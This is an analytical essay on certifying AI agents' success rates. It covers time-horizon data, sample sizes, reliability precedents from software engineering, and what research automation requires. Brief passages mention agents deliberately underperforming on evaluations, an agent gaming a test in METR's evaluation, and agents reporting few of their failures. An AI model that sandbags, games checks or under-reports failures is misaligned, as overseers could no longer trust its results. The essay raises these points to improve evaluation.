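The test depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent apart from the effect of the task's difficulty. If a server fault spoiled a whole batch, the runs would agree for reasons unrelated to the task, and the hazard would seem to rise. Zhao therefore compared runs from different batches, which removes most of this problem but not faults that recur across batches. The spread of difficulty must also be the same for short and long tasks, and the type of curve METR fits must describe the overall success rate correctly.

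Zhao also has to treat a two-hour task as if it were the first two hours of a longer one, but METR never tested the same task at two lengths. This assumption matters most for interpreting his result. Without it, the result could mean only that a task's difficulty for AI grows faster than the time it takes a human, rather than that agents get worse as they work. Zhao is the preprint's only author, and he discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding and that he checked the results himself.

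Another 2026 preprint supports the finding that failures cluster on particular tasks. Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría used the same METR data to calculate the task length at which four runs in a row would all succeed half the time. This length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50 percent horizon, whereas Zhao's formula predicts that it would be four times shorter with a constant hazard.

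A third author, Mahendrakar, argues that the competing accounts describe different levels of the same data. Which account is right barely affects the growth of the 50 percent horizon, but it affects every forecast about high reliability. He recommends that evaluators run each task repeatedly and publish the spread of success rates across tasks, not just the average. Readers could then see a pattern like GPT-5's.

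### Making tasks longer on purpose

Some researchers vary the length of a task directly. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) had nine models, most of them small or older, follow a chain of links. They had to use a tool to find each link, so they couldn't plan the whole route in advance. The table shows the success rates of four of the stronger models.

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
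|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

If the chance of failure were the same at every link, Qwen's 87 percent success rate at 8 links would fall to about 76 percent at 16, but it fell to 13 percent. DeepSeek's 67 percent would fall to 45 percent, but it fell to 27 percent. The percentages look like fractions of 15 attempts, so DeepSeek's shortfall could easily be due to chance, but Qwen's is probably too large for that.

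Mittal's other evidence is mixed. Across four kinds of task, a constant chance of failure per step fit the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But in long runs, agents got 58 percent of steps right in the first third and only 44 percent in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard, meaning that the chance of a first error increases as a run goes on. The drop is weak evidence for that, because agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so many of the later steps were wrong because of an earlier error.

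Task length also matters more for some kinds of work than for others. Khanal and colleagues gave ten open models 396 tasks that take humans from under five minutes to over two hours. They ran each task three times with each of two scaffolds and gave partial credit for finishing parts of a task. The average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 for the shortest group to 0.44 for the longest, but on document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, so a single half-life per agent can't describe both.

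Khanal and colleagues also found that pass^k differed from what it would be if runs were independent. For the stronger models, success rates varied at least 2.4 times as much among long tasks as among short ones, while for mid-level models the ratio was at most about 1.3. This is likely because strong models solve nearly all the short tasks, while the long tasks divide into those they can do and those they can't.

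Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks by inserting extra necessary steps or by joining separate tasks together. They measured length as the smallest number of actions a perfect agent would need, so that an agent's wasted actions would not make a task count as longer. They collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5 and Claude models on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks got longer, a growing share of failures came from bad planning and from forgetting earlier instructions. Agents controlling robots could break down after a handful of steps, while agents on websites coped with similar numbers.

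Adding steps to a task is closer to the experiment needed to follow up Zhao's result, but the longer task can also be harder in other ways. Zhao suggests giving agents the first part of a task, then progressively longer parts of the same task, and repeating the runs at every length. Researchers could also insert errors deliberately to see whether agents recover.

The answer would affect how people should supervise agents. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of failure, an 8-hour half-life and a reliable check on its work. Retrying a failed 8-hour task once raises its success rate from 50 to 75 percent. Splitting the task into two 4-hour halves, with one retry allowed for each, raises the rate to 84 percent. But if the agent fails because it can't do one of the steps, the extra check halfway through only lets people find out sooner that it is stuck.

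## How many tasks does it take to certify a high success rate?

An agent that completes nine of ten test tasks has a measured success rate of 90 percent, but its true rate, the share it would complete of all tasks of that kind, may be much lower. An agent with a true rate of 70 percent would complete at least nine of ten tasks about 15 percent of the time. Certifying a success rate means showing with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at least that high. A test does this if an agent with a lower true rate would pass it at most 5 percent of the time.

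### Tests that allow no failures

The shortest test requires the agent to complete every task. If the tasks are a random sample of the relevant work and the agent's true success rate is p, it completes n tasks in a row with probability p^n. Setting that probability to 5 percent gives the number of tasks:

p^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

For a rate of 80 percent, this is −2.996 / −0.223, or 13.4, so the test needs 14 tasks. The last column of the table shows how often an agent would pass if it failed half as often as the bar allows. At the 80 percent bar, that agent would have a true success rate of 90 percent.

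| Success rate to certify | Tasks needed, all completed | Chance that an agent with half the allowed failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 23% |
| 90% | 29 | 23% |
| 95% | 59 | 22% |
| 98% | 149 | 22% |
| 99% | 299 | 22% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 22% |

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that after n software tests without a failure, the true failure rate is at most about 3/n. Certifying a failure rate ten times lower therefore takes ten times as many tests.

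Good agents often fail these tests. An agent with a true success rate of 90 percent will complete 14 out of 14 tasks only 23 percent of the time (0.9^14). To pass the 14-task test nine times out of ten, it would need a true rate above 99 percent. If a rule treats a threshold as crossed only when an agent passes such a test, an agent well above the threshold will usually go undetected.

### What a larger test buys

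When a test allows some failures, the usual method is the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Its lower limit is the true success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 5 percent of the time. If an agent completes 28 of 30 tasks, its measured rate is 93 percent, but the test certifies only 80.5 percent, because an agent with that true rate would complete at least 28 tasks 5 percent of the time.

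A rule needs to specify whether its interval is one-sided or two-sided. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, sets the lower limit for s successes in n tasks at the 2.5 percent quantile of the beta distribution with parameters s and n − s + 1. It uses 2.5 percent because the interval also has an upper limit, and each side gets half of the 5 percent. With this limit, 14 successes in 14 tasks certify a success rate of only 77 percent, and certifying 80 percent takes 17 successes in 17 tasks.

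Each test in the next table certifies an 80 percent success rate, meaning that an agent whose true rate is exactly 80 percent would pass it less than 5 percent of the time.

| Tasks | Failures allowed | A 90 percent agent passes | A 95 percent agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 23% | 49% |
| 30 | 2 | 41% | 81% |
| 50 | 5 | 62% | 96% |
| 100 | 13 | 88% | Over 99% |

The larger tests are much less likely to reject a good agent, without being more likely to pass a poor one. They also let an agent pass with a measured success rate closer to the required rate. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives similar figures for a simulated robot, with a failure limit of 5 percent and 90 percent confidence. The robot can pass with no failures in 45 trials, up to 10 in 306, or up to 50 in 1,202, which is a measured failure rate of 4.2 percent.

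### Why six runs are not six tasks

Testers can cheaply run an agent several times on the same task. Extra runs provide less evidence than new tasks, because agents tend to succeed or fail on the same tasks each time, as the previous section explained. The correlation r measures how strongly runs of one task agree. It is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if every run of a task has the same result. With m tasks and k runs of each, the results are about as informative as this number of independent tasks:

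n = mk / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 50 tasks, six runs of each and a correlation of 0.8 between runs of the same task, the effective sample size n is 300 / (1 + 5 × 0.8), or 60. One run of each task would give an n of 50, so the other 250 runs add only 10. More runs of the same tasks could not raise n above 62.5 (50 / 0.8).

A correlation of 0.8 is realistic. Zhao's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 implies that two runs of a task at the model's 50 percent horizon both succeed about 45 percent of the time. That figure would be 25 percent if runs were independent and 50 percent if they always agreed, so 45 percent is four-fifths of the way between them. GPT-5's mix of consistent and varying results, described earlier, gives a correlation of about two-thirds, which would make the 300 runs equivalent to 69 tasks. Treating repeated runs as independent makes results look more precise than they are, and *evalci*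 (2026), a software library for comparing test results, includes a correction for this.

The difference is largest where tasks are scarce. If an agent passed all six runs of each of METR's five tasks of 16 hours or more, counting the 30 runs as 30 tasks would certify a 90 percent success rate. At a correlation of 0.8, the runs are equivalent to about six tasks, which certify only 61 percent. Even an agent that passed every run could therefore not have shown an 80 percent success rate on these tasks.

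Separate tasks can also resemble one another. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of related tasks. A perfect score would certify a success rate of 98.7 percent if all 228 tasks were independent, but only 96.3 percent if each family counted as one task. Khanal and colleagues made one of the larger task sets that vary task length. It has 99 tasks in each of four length bands, but only 33 of those are for each of three kinds of work, and a perfect score on 33 tasks certifies 91 percent.

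### What the tasks cost

If a threshold specifies a task length, someone has to establish how long each task takes a person. Certifying a 99 percent success rate on 40-hour tasks requires 299 tasks, and timing one person on each takes 11,960 hours. At METR's figure of 167 working hours a month, that is about six years of work for one person.

Each task needs at least one timed human attempt. METR typically had about four people attempt each task, and doing the same here would bring the total to about 48,000 hours, or 24 working years. At an assumed 100 dollars an hour, one attempt per task would cost 1.2 million dollars and four would cost 4.8 million. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, describes both making tasks and timing people on them as "super expensive" but gives no price.

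The hours needed to time the tasks fall quickly as the required success rate drops. Fourteen 40-hour tasks take 560 hours to time, and the 100-task test, which rejects far fewer good agents, takes 4,000. The total also rises quickly with task length. For month-long tasks, the 99 percent test would need about 50,000 hours with one person per task.

Running the agent is quick by comparison. METR estimates that about 1,000 runs would take a day if nothing broke, so evaluators may be inclined to add runs instead of tasks.

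### Faulty tasks put a ceiling on the score

Kwa sets two conditions for measuring a 99 percent time horizon. Each band of task lengths would need about 300 highly varied tasks, so a suite with six bands would need 1,800, about eight times as many as METR's 228. The variety matters because a narrow set could miss the kind of task on which an agent would fail in real use. The suite must also have far fewer than 1 percent of its tasks broken, unfair or wrongly scored. If 2 percent were, even the best agents would level off at 98 percent success, and every model's 99 percent horizon would come out as zero.

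Even a small share of faulty tasks can make a test that allows no failures unreliable. If 1 percent of tasks are faulty and impossible to pass, a perfect agent would pass a 299-task test only 5 percent of the time (0.99^299). An agent that fails 1 percent of tasks would pass a test without faulty tasks just as often. If only one task in 1,000 is faulty, the perfect agent still fails the test about a quarter of the time. Allowing some failures helps, but only if faulty tasks are much rarer than the failures that the required success rate permits.

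A tester could reasonably inspect every failure and remove the broken tasks, but this favours the agent unless someone inspects the successes just as carefully, because a scorer can also accept wrong work. If the scorer accepts half of the work it should reject, an agent that fails 2 percent of its tasks appears to fail only 1 percent.

### What engineers found when they tested very reliable software

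Testing soon becomes impractical when the required success rate is much above 99 percent. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) calculates how long it would take to test a program whose chance of failing in ten hours must be one in a billion. Such a program would fail about once in 10 billion hours. One copy would take more than a million years to run that long, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years.

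Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered whether engineers could fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

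They found one exception, for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, all the tests together would take 16 days. A research agent also starts few projects compared with a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second, but each test of the agent takes minutes or hours, and someone has to judge the result.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a tester who starts with no other information and sees a program run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running another t hours. To claim that a program will probably run for a billion hours, the tester would therefore have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing. If the tester has only 1,000 hours and wants to claim a million, nearly all the confidence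 has to come from what the tester believed before the test.

Their paper also shows why fixing faults is not enough to establish high reliability. In data from one command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the current average time between failures after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Each improvement took proportionally more testing than the last because testing finds the most frequent faults first. A fix may also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't assume the new version is as reliable as the old one. Retraining an agent raises the same problem, and if the new training uses the tasks that the agent failed, those tasks can no longer test it.

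Combining two agents reduces the number of tasks needed to certify a high success rate only if the agents rarely fail on the same tasks. Suppose a company certifies each agent at 90 percent with 29 tasks. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only 1 in 100 tasks, so the company could claim with 58 tasks instead of 299 that at least one agent will succeed 99 percent of the time. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that even programs written by separate teams fail together more often than chance would predict, because some inputs are difficult for all of them. If the two agents tend to fail on the same tasks, their combined success rate would be much lower than 99 percent.

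No one expects research agents to be as reliable as flight software, and tests with tens or hundreds of tasks can certify success rates from 80 to 99 percent. The engineers' results matter more for rare, serious failures, such as an agent destroying data. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard, IEC 61508, whose strictest level requires the chance of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate reliability this high.

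### Ways to manage with fewer tasks

A tester can check the results as they come in and stop once they are clear enough, but each extra check gives a poor agent another chance to pass. Suppose a tester certifies an 80 percent success rate if an agent completes 14 of 14 tasks. Otherwise, the tester continues to 22 tasks and accepts one failure in total, then to 30 and accepts two. An agent with a true rate of exactly 80 percent would pass any one of these tests less than 5 percent of the time, but it would pass at least one of them 8.6 percent of the time.

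A valid sequential test has stricter pass marks to allow for the repeated checks. With one that Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, a tester could distinguish an agent with a 90 percent success rate from one with an 80 percent rate in about 65 tasks on average if the true rate is 90 percent, or 45 if it is 80 percent. A fixed-size test with the same error rates (5 percent for passing the 80 percent agent and 10 percent for failing the 90 percent agent) would need about 110. But to pass Wald's test, an agent would have to complete at least 25 tasks, so completing its first 14 would no longer be enough.

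The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes that the savings from sequential testing vary with difficulty, and that an agent whose true success rate is close to the required rate can take a long time to classify. Two evaluations of the same agent may also stop at different points, which makes results harder to reproduce, according to *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026). *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that a Bayesian stopping rule, which updates an estimate of the success rate after each result, can go wrong if the model changes during the test or the tester picks tasks in response to earlier results. No sequential rule can certify a 99 percent success rate with fewer than 299 successes.

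If the previous version of an agent completed 20 of 20 similar tasks, a tester might count those results and require only nine more successes from the new version to reach the 29 needed to certify a 90 percent success rate. This assumes the new version is at least as good on every kind of task. It may not be, since OpenAI's o3 had a shorter 80 percent horizon than an older Anthropic model in one analysis.

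Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a related argument, that a product can be trusted because the same methods produced good ones before. If all n earlier attempts succeeded and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1) / (n + 2). If five successive models had met a reliability bar, the expected chance that the sixth would meet it is 6/7, or 86 percent, so the sixth would still need its own test. This figure is probably too high because the formula treats each new model as another attempt at the same thing. They also found that a good record and a long failure-free test together give more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

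**Fitting a curve across task lengths.** METR fits a curve to results at every task length, so it doesn't need hundreds of tasks in each band. This works if the curve has the right shape, which is most doubtful at high success rates. Evaluators can also pool results from different models, as the shared spline described earlier does, but this assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model. A shared curve also can't certify success on 40-hour tasks when the longest task in the data takes 30 hours, because difficulty might rise faster or slower beyond that point.

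Testers could also save many tasks with a weaker assumption, that success never rises with task length. An agent that passes a 299-task test on 40-hour tasks would then also have shown 99 percent success on shorter ones, so the tester would not need a separate test for each length band. Agents sometimes fail easy tasks for odd reasons, though, so it would still be sensible to check a few short tasks.

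Experts can estimate how long a task would take instead of doing it, as they did for 29 percent of METR's suite. If each estimate took an hour, 299 estimates would take about 300 hours, compared with about 12,000 to do the tasks. Random errors in the estimates would partly cancel out, but a consistent error would not. If experts thought 20-hour tasks took 40 hours, the agent would be certified for 40-hour tasks after being tested on 20-hour ones.

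Zhao's analysis shows that the choice between measured and estimated human times can affect conclusions. He compared two-run success with single-run success on a scale where 1 means that agents have a constant chance of failure as they work. His median estimate was 0.78 on tasks with measured times and 0.98 on tasks with estimated times. These estimates cover different numbers of models, so estimation may not explain all of the gap. A less time-consuming compromise would be to time people on a random tenth of the tasks, which would take about 1,200 hours, and use the results to correct the estimates for the rest.

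### Proving that a threshold has or has not been crossed

An agent that is not certified may still meet the bar. With 14 tasks and an 80 percent bar, a perfect score certifies the agent, and eight successes or fewer show with 95 percent confidence that its true rate is below 80 percent. Scores from nine to 13 are inconclusive. With 100 tasks, the inconclusive range is 73 to 86 successes, a much smaller share of the test.

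A rule therefore has to specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. The table compares a rule that triggers action only if the test shows the agent's success rate is above 80 percent with one that triggers action unless the test shows it is below 80 percent. The percentages in the table are the chance that each rule triggers action.

| True success rate | Acts on proof, 14 tasks | Acts unless disproved, 14 tasks | Acts on proof, 100 tasks | Acts unless disproved, 100 tasks |
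|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23% | Over 99% | 88% | Over 99% |
| 80% | 4% | 96% | 5% | 97% |
| 70% | 1% | 78% | Under 1% | 30% |
| 60% | Under 1% | 49% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

With 14 tasks, the rule that requires proof of a crossing would miss a 90 percent agent about three times in four. The rule that applies restrictions unless the company disproves the crossing would restrict a 60 percent agent about half the time. A company that wants to avoid restrictions benefits from a small test under the first rule, but under the second, a company with a weak agent has a reason to pay for a large one.

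Ruling out an ability is especially hard when rare successes matter. If an agent fails all 299 different tasks in a test, we can be 95 percent confident that it succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. But 100 independent attempts might still have up to a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies limits on the chance that an agent completes a task within a set number of attempts, warns against treating such limits as unconditional safety claims. The limits depend on assumptions that audits do not test, and changing those assumptions can substantially change the safe number of attempts.

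A failed attempt is also weaker evidence about ability than a successful one. An agent that succeeds without cheating can do the task, but one that fails may have had a poor scaffold or too few tokens, or may have deliberately underperformed. METR therefore tries out its scaffold beforehand and checks after the runs whether the model had enough tokens. A company that claims a threshold has not been crossed has to show that it got the best out of the agent, and adding more tasks cannot show that if the set-up was wrong for all of them.

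## What success rate does research work need?

Certifying a 99 percent success rate takes at least 299 tasks, so it matters whether research needs agents that reliable. That depends on how serious a failure is, and therefore largely on how easily people can tell a failed result from a good one.

### When handing over a task saves time

Suppose a task would take a skilled person T hours. Handing it to an agent costs s hours to set up, mostly writing instructions, and c hours to check the result. If the agent succeeds with probability p and a person redoes the whole task after a failure, the expected human time is:

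s + c + (1 − p) × T

This is less than T when:

p > (s + c) / T

For an 8-hour task with half an hour of set-up, the agent must succeed 19 percent of the time to break even on time if checking takes one hour (1.5/8) and 81 percent if it takes six (6.5/8). With six hours of checking, even an agent that never failed would save only an hour and a half.

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's study of professional tasks, uses the same formula to estimate how much time models save. It adds the model's working time, the expert's review time, and the time to do the task by hand multiplied by the chance that the expert did not prefer the model's work to a human's. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that review alone would limit GPT-5 to a 3.6-fold speed-up on these tasks, however good its work, so the break-even success rate is about 28 percent (1/3.6). *GDPval* estimates that GPT-5's speed-up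 after review and repairs is 1.12 to 1.39 times. By the formula, 1.12 corresponds to a success rate of about 39 percent, so an agent well above break-even saved only about a tenth of the expert's time.

The formula assumes that checks catch every failure, that a person then redoes the task from scratch and succeeds, and that the agent's computing costs nothing. Starting again is often unnecessary. In METR's small study of code that passed automatic tests but wasn't ready to use, repairs took about a third of the original time. If every failure were that easy to repair, the required success rate would drop from 81 percent to 44 percent, and with a one-hour check, handing over the task would be worthwhile even if the agent never succeeded.

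People also need realistic estimates of the success rate and the checking time. In a METR trial, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools from early 2025. David Rein of METR says in the AXRP interview that people badly misjudged how much the tools had sped them up. Today's tools are much better, but a researcher who overestimates an agent can still hand over tasks that would be quicker to do by hand.

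### What undetected failures do

Now suppose the check catches only a share d of the failures, and each one it misses costs L hours later, because people build on a wrong result. The condition becomes:

p > 1 − (T − s − c) / (d × T + (1 − d) × L)

The table gives the break-even success rate for the same 8-hour task with a one-hour check.

| Failures the check catches | A missed failure costs 80 hours | A missed failure costs 800 hours |
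|---|---|---|
| All | 19% | 19% |
| 80 percent | 71% | 96% |
| Half | 85% | 98% |

Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, says that some tasks, which are critical to get right and hard to verify, need a success rate of 98 percent or more to be worth automating. These conditions are in the bottom right of the table. The 19 percent and 98 percent thresholds can both be correct for the same 8-hour task.

A very high success rate also matters to anyone who wants to stop checking the agent's work. If a one-hour check catches every failure, and a failure wastes 8 hours when caught and 80 when missed, skipping the check saves time only when the agent fails less than once in 72 tasks, which is a success rate above about 98.6 percent.

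Lijo's model lets the worker decide how long to check each draft. In his example, a worker takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten to fix it, while an error that slips through loses the worker ten hours. The worker should skip checking only when fewer than 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. While the error rate is higher than that, a worker who knows the true rate checks for less time as the AI improves, so errors keep slipping through at a rate of 0.85 percent. If research works this way, better agents will at first make it faster without making its results more trustworthy. The constant rate is exact under Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors and approximate under others.

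Trusting the agent too much makes work faster but lowers its quality. If the worker in Lijo's example believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are, measured time can fall by about 12 minutes per task while the total loss, with later damage counted in minutes, rises by 33.5 minutes. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When he understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it was given the true rate. He tested only one AI model as a reviewer, so human reviewers may behave differently.

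Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, also account for human failures. In one of their examples, a person succeeds on 75 percent of tasks and the AI on 65 percent, so delegating without checking lowers the success rate by ten percentage points. If the person redoes the failures they catch, with the same 75 percent chance of success, they must catch at least 38 percent of the AI's errors to match working alone. In the model, a worker may also reasonably skip checks that the employer would want, because a failure harms the worker less. An AI company's staff could likewise skip checks on agents' experiments, especially under pressure to publish or ship.

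### Chains of steps

Research projects consist of steps that depend on one another. If an agent has an 80 percent chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the project, it completes a ten-step project 11 percent of the time (0.8^10). To complete a 20-step project 90 percent of the time, it needs a success rate of 99.5 percent per step (0.9^(1/20)). This is the main argument that research needs "many nines", meaning success rates such as 99 or 99.9 percent.

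The argument is much weaker if someone catches and repairs errors along the way. The table gives the success rate per step that a 20-step project needs for a 90 percent chance of success, assuming that a check after each step catches every failure and that retries are independent.

| Retries allowed per step | Success rate needed per step |
|---|---|
| None | 99.5% |
| One | 93% |
| Two | 83% |

Imperfect checks reduce this benefit. With one retry per step, the agent that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes all ten steps 66 percent of the time if the checks catch every failure, but only 47 percent if they catch four in five. Retries also help less than the table suggests because agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

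For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 ratings of AI output on text-based job tasks from people who had done that kind of work. Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate only from 60 to about 52 percent. If the longer task were a chain of ten independent tasks that all had to succeed, the rate would have fallen below 1 percent (0.6^10). They suggest that the steepness of the decline may reflect how many steps depend on one another, in which case much ordinary office work has few such steps. Success falls more steeply with length on METR's software tasks, and research may be closer to those.

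A gentle decline also makes very high success rates slow to reach. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the average failure rate halves every 2.4 to 3.2 years. At that pace, going from 80 to 98 percent success, a tenfold drop in failures, would take 8 to 11 years. Their data end in the third quarter of 2025 and do not focus on research, so this estimate is a poor forecast for AI laboratories. But if research needed 98 percent success on every task, a threshold based on time horizons could trigger years too early.

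### Testing both positions on research tasks

People who think a 50 percent success rate is informative argue that a company can run many attempts at once and keep the good ones. Failed experiments are normal in AI research, and a company can usually contain a bad one by limiting its computing power and access. Rein's rule of thumb is that at a time horizon of about 40 hours, it becomes at least plausible that companies could delegate weeks of work to AI and speed up progress considerably. He stresses that METR doesn't really know, and says the developer trial made him less sure.

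Speeding up a training program is a good case for this view. Suppose an engineer would need 40 hours to make the program 10 percent faster without harming the resulting model, and an agent manages it in one attempt out of ten. Software can time the new program and test the model, so no one has to review the failures. Twenty independent attempts produce at least one success 88 percent of the time. If writing instructions takes one hour and reviewing one successful attempt takes two, the job takes about 7.6 hours of human time on average, roughly a fifth of the original 40. That average includes the cases in which all 20 attempts fail and an engineer does the job.

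The main danger is an agent that games the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation. If one attempt in ten really speeds up the program and one in twenty only appears to, a third of the passing results are false, and the two-hour review may no longer be enough to catch them.

It is much harder to check whether a research finding is real. An agent might report that a new way of filtering data improves a model, when the improvement came from a bug, an unfair comparison or chance. Checking this can mean repeating most of the experiment, which puts the task near the 81 percent bar. Suppose the agent tests 100 ideas, ten of which work, and judges each one correctly at the rate in the first column.

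| Correct conclusions | Good ideas reported as working | Bad ideas reported as working | Reported successes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| 90% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 98% | 9.8 | 1.8 | 84% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.9 | 92% |

An agent that is right nine times in ten would produce as many false discoveries as true ones, because most of the ideas it tests are bad. People who want much higher reliability have a strong argument in this case. But a company could instead have two agents test every idea and keep only the ones that both report as working. If each agent is 90 percent reliable, nine in ten of the remaining discoveries would be real, though the company would lose about a fifth of the good ideas. This works only if the agents make different mistakes, so it would fail if both used the same faulty dataset.

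The low bar is therefore right for work that a program can score, and the high bar for conclusions that people will build on without repeating the experiment. Companies can move some work from the second group to the first by writing better tests. Moving all of it would take a great deal of computing power, because an improvement that holds in a small model may fail in a large one and so needs testing at full scale.

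For a rule meant to detect accelerating AI progress, the low bar is probably safer for scorable work, because faster programs and more efficient training methods could speed up research considerably even if agents remained poor at judging which findings are real.

### What researchers told Epoch AI

Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports a similar distinction and lists reliability among the obstacles that its eight participants raised. One asked what to conclude if an agent tried a method from a paper and returned code that didn't compile, since the method might be bad or the agent might have made a mistake. A researcher who can't tell which has learned nothing about the method and may drop a good idea. Two participants stressed that fully automating a task would probably require high reliability, and that tests of agents would have to examine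 reliability in depth.

The reliability required varied by stage of research. Owen's full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), rates debugging as easier to automate partly because people can verify a fix, so reliability matters less. Monitoring training runs is repetitive but may need high reliability, presumably because a missed fault can waste expensive computing time. Analysing results requires both high reliability and reasoning about new situations, and Owen puts it among the hardest stages to automate.

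Most participants thought that agents could be useful without being reliable at everything. Six of the eight predicted that AI able to fix bugs like the example they saw, a fault in code for graphics chips, would significantly speed up their research. One noted that AI could help without solving the trickiest bugs, which appear only intermittently. Five also predicted a significant speed-up from AI that could make a well-defined change to a model, although some sceptical feedback was that unreliability would limit its usefulness.

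Eight interviews are a small sample, and the participants were imagining agents much weaker than those of 2026. Their forecasts have probably aged worse than their account of which stages are hard to check, because the difficulty of checking a bug fix or an interpretation depends less on which agent produced it.

### How often skilled people succeed

People fail at long tasks too, so requiring an 80 or 99 percent success rate may hold an agent to a higher standard than anyone applies to researchers. METR's skilled contractors made about 460 attempts at the HCAST tasks in its original suite, and Kwa and colleagues counted 286 successes, or 62 percent. They excluded a few attempts for reasons such as the use of forbidden AI tools, so the true success rate may be slightly different.

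Contractors also succeeded less often on longer tasks. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses the curve that METR fitted to the contractors' results. The next table compares that curve with the earlier one for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Task length | METR's contractors | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 67% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 35% | 50% |
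| 8 hours | 29% | 43% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 33% |

The post argues that these human rates are a better standard than a fixed 50 or 80 percent, because a fixed rate has no known connection to what people achieve. By this standard, Opus 4.5 had already overtaken the contractors at every task length METR tested. The 444 billion minutes in the title is the task length at which the human and model curves would cross. The post warns against taking it literally, because the curves are almost parallel and a tiny change in either would move the crossing far. If better-motivated people succeeded on half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22 percent, Opus 4.5 would beat them only on tasks shorter than 36 minutes.

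Better-motivated people would probably do better, since METR's pay scheme gave contractors a reason to abandon hard tasks. Rein adds that some may have become bored or lacked the right expertise. A company's own researchers also know their projects and can ask colleagues for help. The contractors' performance is therefore a weak standard for judging whether AI could replace employees, although it is the best measured one available.

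The break-even calculation still has to account for human failure. If a person succeeds a share h of the time, and a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, one good result takes T/h hours of human work on average, and the agent's break-even success rate becomes h × (s + c)/T. For the 8-hour task with six hours of checking, the break-even rate is 81 percent if people never fail, 65 percent if they succeed 80 percent of the time, and 24 percent if they succeed at the contractors' measured rate.

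An agent and a person with the same success rate may not be equally safe to rely on, because they can fail in different ways. If a contractor gives up after three hours, the employer knows to assign someone else, whereas someone has to discover that an agent's plausible answer is wrong. If a person and an agent both succeed on 70 percent of tasks, but the person reports most failures and the agent reports few, the agent's work needs far more checking. A fair comparison would therefore record both how many failures each had and how many each reported.

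## How much research do agents finish without help inside the laboratories?

Nearly all the success rates so far come from tasks written to test agents. In 2026 OpenAI twice published success rates for the tasks its researchers give to agents, and Anthropic estimated how much of its research Claude leads. Both companies were reporting on their own work and relied at least partly on AI systems for the ratings.

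### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI explained its method in September. An "agentic classifier", an AI agent that labels records of other agents' work, judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and counted anyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can shift the rate in either direction. Suppose the classifier labels 100 tasks as 40 successes, 45 failures and 15 unclear cases. The reported rate is 40 out of 85, or 47 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 55 percent. The unclear cases probably also differ from the clear ones, because a test can show that a bug is gone, while a poor experimental design may look fine for weeks.

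The September figures included tasks that people had helped with, which made up over half of the successes in the four-to-eight-hour range. In November OpenAI reported the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, that share rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

Combining the two disclosures gives a rough estimate. If more than half of all successes on the longer tasks still needed help in October, agents succeeded, with or without help, on more than 70 percent of those tasks, more than twice the share they finished alone. The real figure could be lower, because OpenAI revised its method between the two posts and the need for help may have fallen.

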